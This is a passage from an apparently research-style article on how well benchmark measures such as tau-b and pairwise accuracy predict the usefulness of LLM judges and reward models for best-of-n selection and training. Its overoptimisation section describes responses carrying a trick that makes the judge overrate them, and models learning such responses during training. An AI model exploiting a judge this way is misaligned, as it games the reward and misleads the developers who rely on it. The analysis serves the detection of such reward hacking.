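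These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. An interval of about ±2 points on 5,000 prompts would widen to roughly ±16 points on 100 and ±25 on 40, so the tests are too small to show that pairwise judging is worse. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a large gain in best-of-2 selection will hold for longer lists.

### A best-of-eight test

Wen and colleagues tested whether judges that rank responses well on IF-RewardBench also select good responses to new instructions. They took 300 new instructions from a chat service and had one of 16 language models write eight responses to each. Annotators checked which requirements every response met. Fifteen judges chose a response for each instruction by comparing or scoring whole responses, and twelve of the judges also chose using checklists. Each judge's result was the average share of requirements that its chosen responses met.

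Wen and colleagues reported the link between benchmark scores and these results as Somers' D. Calculating tau-b from their published table gives the following values. A value of 1 would mean that the benchmark ranked the judges exactly as the selection test did.

| Benchmark | Measure it uses | Tau-b with selection, no checklist (15 judges) | Tau-b with selection, checklist (12 judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
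| IF-RewardBench | within-prompt tau-b | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | pairwise accuracy | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| RewardBench 2, instruction-following part | top-1 accuracy | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| IFBench | pairwise accuracy | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Without checklists, IF-RewardBench reversed 9 of the 105 pairs of judges, while the other benchmarks reversed 19 to 22. This is encouraging for tau-b, but the benchmarks differ in much more than their measures. IF-RewardBench has more varied instructions than the others, and its gold rankings come from the same kind of annotation as the selection test. Its advantage might have been just as large with accuracy as the measure.

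With checklists, IF-RewardBench's lead over RewardBench 2 shrinks from 0.22 to 0.04. Even that comparison favours IF-RewardBench, because it is the only benchmark whose scores in that column also come from judges using checklists.

The selection results also range only from 0.796 to 0.857. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest result, and its tau-b on IF-RewardBench was 0.000, so choosing at random would probably score about 0.80. Four judges in the middle scored between 0.815 and 0.819. Over 300 instructions, a gap of 0.004 equals little more than one response meeting all its requirements instead of none. Another sample of instructions could easily put these four in a different order.

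Better data can improve a benchmark's predictions without any change of measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses that are both of good general quality but differ in how well they suit a particular user. It scores judges by ordinary pairwise accuracy, yet its scores correlated more strongly with the results of best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning than scores from earlier benchmarks for personalised reward models did. A benchmark's success at prediction is therefore weak evidence for the measure it uses.

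### Training with nine reward models

The main evidence that seems to count against Kendall's coefficient comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained language models with nine reward models and had people compare the results. They collected 8,000 prompts and generated 16 responses to each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they labelled the highest-scored response to each prompt "chosen" and one at a randomly drawn rank "rejected".

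Frick and colleagues trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine trained models and three untrained ones over six days in September 2024. Each model received an Arena score based on these votes.

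| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Kendall correlation | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
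| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

The original Llama model scored 1178, so training with the last four reward models had no detectable benefit. Across the nine reward models, the Arena score has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with accuracy and only 0.06 with the Kendall column. Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on individual pairs is the best predictor.

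The Kendall column compares rankings of 20 language models, so this result does not test within-prompt tau-b, which compares rankings of responses to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 models by how often the reward model preferred their responses, and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the highest Kendall correlation of the nine reward models but the lowest accuracy. This is possible because errors on individual pairs can cancel when a ranking averages over thousands of pairs. Training uses the individual verdicts, so those errors enter the data.

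The accuracy measure is closer to within-prompt tau-b, since both compare responses to the same prompt. Each human vote covers a single pair of responses, and Frick and colleagues left out tie votes. So if the reward models never tied, average tau-b would have predicted the Arena scores exactly as well as accuracy.

PPE Correctness is Frick and colleagues' dataset of right-or-wrong labels. On it, pairwise accuracy and AUC predicted the Arena scores better than measures based on the response the reward model would select. AUC depends on the order of all the correct and incorrect responses, so this finding mildly favours measures of the whole ranking over top-1 accuracy for this kind of training. This is plausible because the rejected response is drawn at random and can come from anywhere in the list.

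Nine reward models are too few for precise conclusions. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.09 to 0.93, and the one for 0.06 runs from about −0.63 to 0.70. Leaving out just one model, Skywork-Gemma-27B, changes the two correlations to 0.65 and 0.27. Frick and colleagues also examined 12 measures in 12 domains, so some of the highest correlations they found will be partly due to chance.

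They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt predicted the Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation is that the language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This finding would be useful if it holds up.

A later study, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), also found a link between accuracy and training results. People labeled 931 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on Android phones, and LLM judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded. When Wang and colleagues used judges to train agents by reinforcement learning, the more accurate the judge, the better the resulting agent. The judges assessed one attempt at a time, however, so the study doesn't show whether pairwise accuracy or tau-b would be better for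 ranked responses.

### Why order is not enough for training

DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, uses only the order of a reward model's scores. Many forms of reinforcement learning also use the size of the differences between scores, which neither tau-b nor pairwise accuracy measures.

A common training objective rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Two responses that were equally likely at the start therefore end up with odds of

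exp(difference in scores / β).

With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.02 gives odds of 1.2 to 1, and a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 148 to 1. A judge that ranks responses correctly but exaggerates the differences between them could make a model almost stop producing a response that was only slightly worse.

The spread of the scores also affects how fast a model learns. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update for a prompt is the average of

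(score − average score) × g,

where g is the change to the model that would make that response more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square size of g. If a judge gives almost the same score to everything the model writes for a prompt, the model will learn very little from that prompt, even when the order is perfect.

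A higher learning rate can compensate when a judge's scores for responses to the same prompt differ only slightly on every prompt, but not when they differ a lot on easy prompts and very little on hard ones. The size of these differences also depends on the model being trained. A judge may give clearly different scores to a weak model's varied responses but nearly equal scores to a stronger model's, so training with the same judge can work well for the weak model and be slow for the stronger one.

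Standardising scores within each group removes this limit but magnifies noise. Whether a small spread is harmful therefore depends on the training method. No measure calculated from the judge's ranking alone can account for that.

### When optimisation changes the responses

A benchmark tests a judge on responses that existing models wrote. Selection and training favour the responses the judge scores highest, including any it overrates. The harder a developer optimises, the more these overrated responses affect the results, a problem called overoptimisation.

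Suppose 2% of a model's responses contain a trick that makes the judge give them the highest score, although they are the worst responses. The judge orders all the others perfectly. A pair is in the wrong order only if exactly one of its responses contains the trick, which happens with a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04. Expected tau-b is therefore about 0.92, whatever the length of the list. The chance of selecting a response with the trick rises quickly with the number of candidates:

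| Candidates | Chance of selecting a response with the trick |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 32 | 48% |
| 128 | 92% |

Training can have a similar effect, because it makes responses with the trick more common. Tau-b computed on the original responses would hardly help predict this.

Frick and colleagues saw signs of this in real reward models. They plotted the average correctness of the selected response as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, the curves for many reward models eventually fell, so choosing from more candidates made the result worse. A curve like this takes little work to produce once the responses have gold labels, and it should extend to at least as many candidates as the developer plans to use.

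Training can still go wrong when a curve keeps rising to 32 candidates, because over many updates a model can learn to write kinds of response that were absent from the original 32. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the judges' scores kept rising while a stronger model's scores fell, so developers need to keep checking against another source of gold scores during training.

### An experiment to isolate the measure

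Testing whether tau-b or accuracy predicts results better requires holding everything else constant. A suitable experiment would have five steps:

1. Collect several hundred prompts with at least eight responses each, written by the model that will later be used for selection or training, and obtain gold scores for all of them.
2. Have a large and varied group of judges score the same responses, including judges that often tie and judges that rarely do.
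3. Calculate tau-b, half-credit accuracy, top-1 accuracy and recovery from the same scores.
4. Use every judge for best-of-n selection on new prompts, and use some of them to train copies of one language model, with several training runs per judge.
5. Calculate how closely each measure predicts the new results, and use a bootstrap over both judges and prompts to estimate the error in the difference between measures.

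New prompts are necessary because a judge that was lucky on the original prompts would score well on both the measure and the outcome. Repeated training runs show how much the results vary when the judge stays the same. If the true correlation is 0.8, increasing the number of judges from 15 to 60 reduces the standard error of the estimated correlation from about 0.09 to 0.05.

Part of this would take very little work. Wen and colleagues already have the verdicts needed to calculate accuracy for their 15 judges on IF-RewardBench, and could test whether it or tau-b better predicts their best-of-eight results. Researchers could also round a judge's scores more or less coarsely to create versions with different numbers of ties, then run best-of-n selection with each version on existing responses.

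There is a theoretical reason to expect half-credit accuracy to predict selection results better than tau-b when judges differ in how often they tie. If the selection program breaks ties for first place at random, then randomly breaking all of a judge's ties in advance would not change the expected quality of the selected response. It would also leave half-credit accuracy the same on average but could lower tau-b, so two judges that are equally useful for selection can have different tau-b values. The experiment would show whether this matters much in practice, or whether differences in the prompts and responses matter more.
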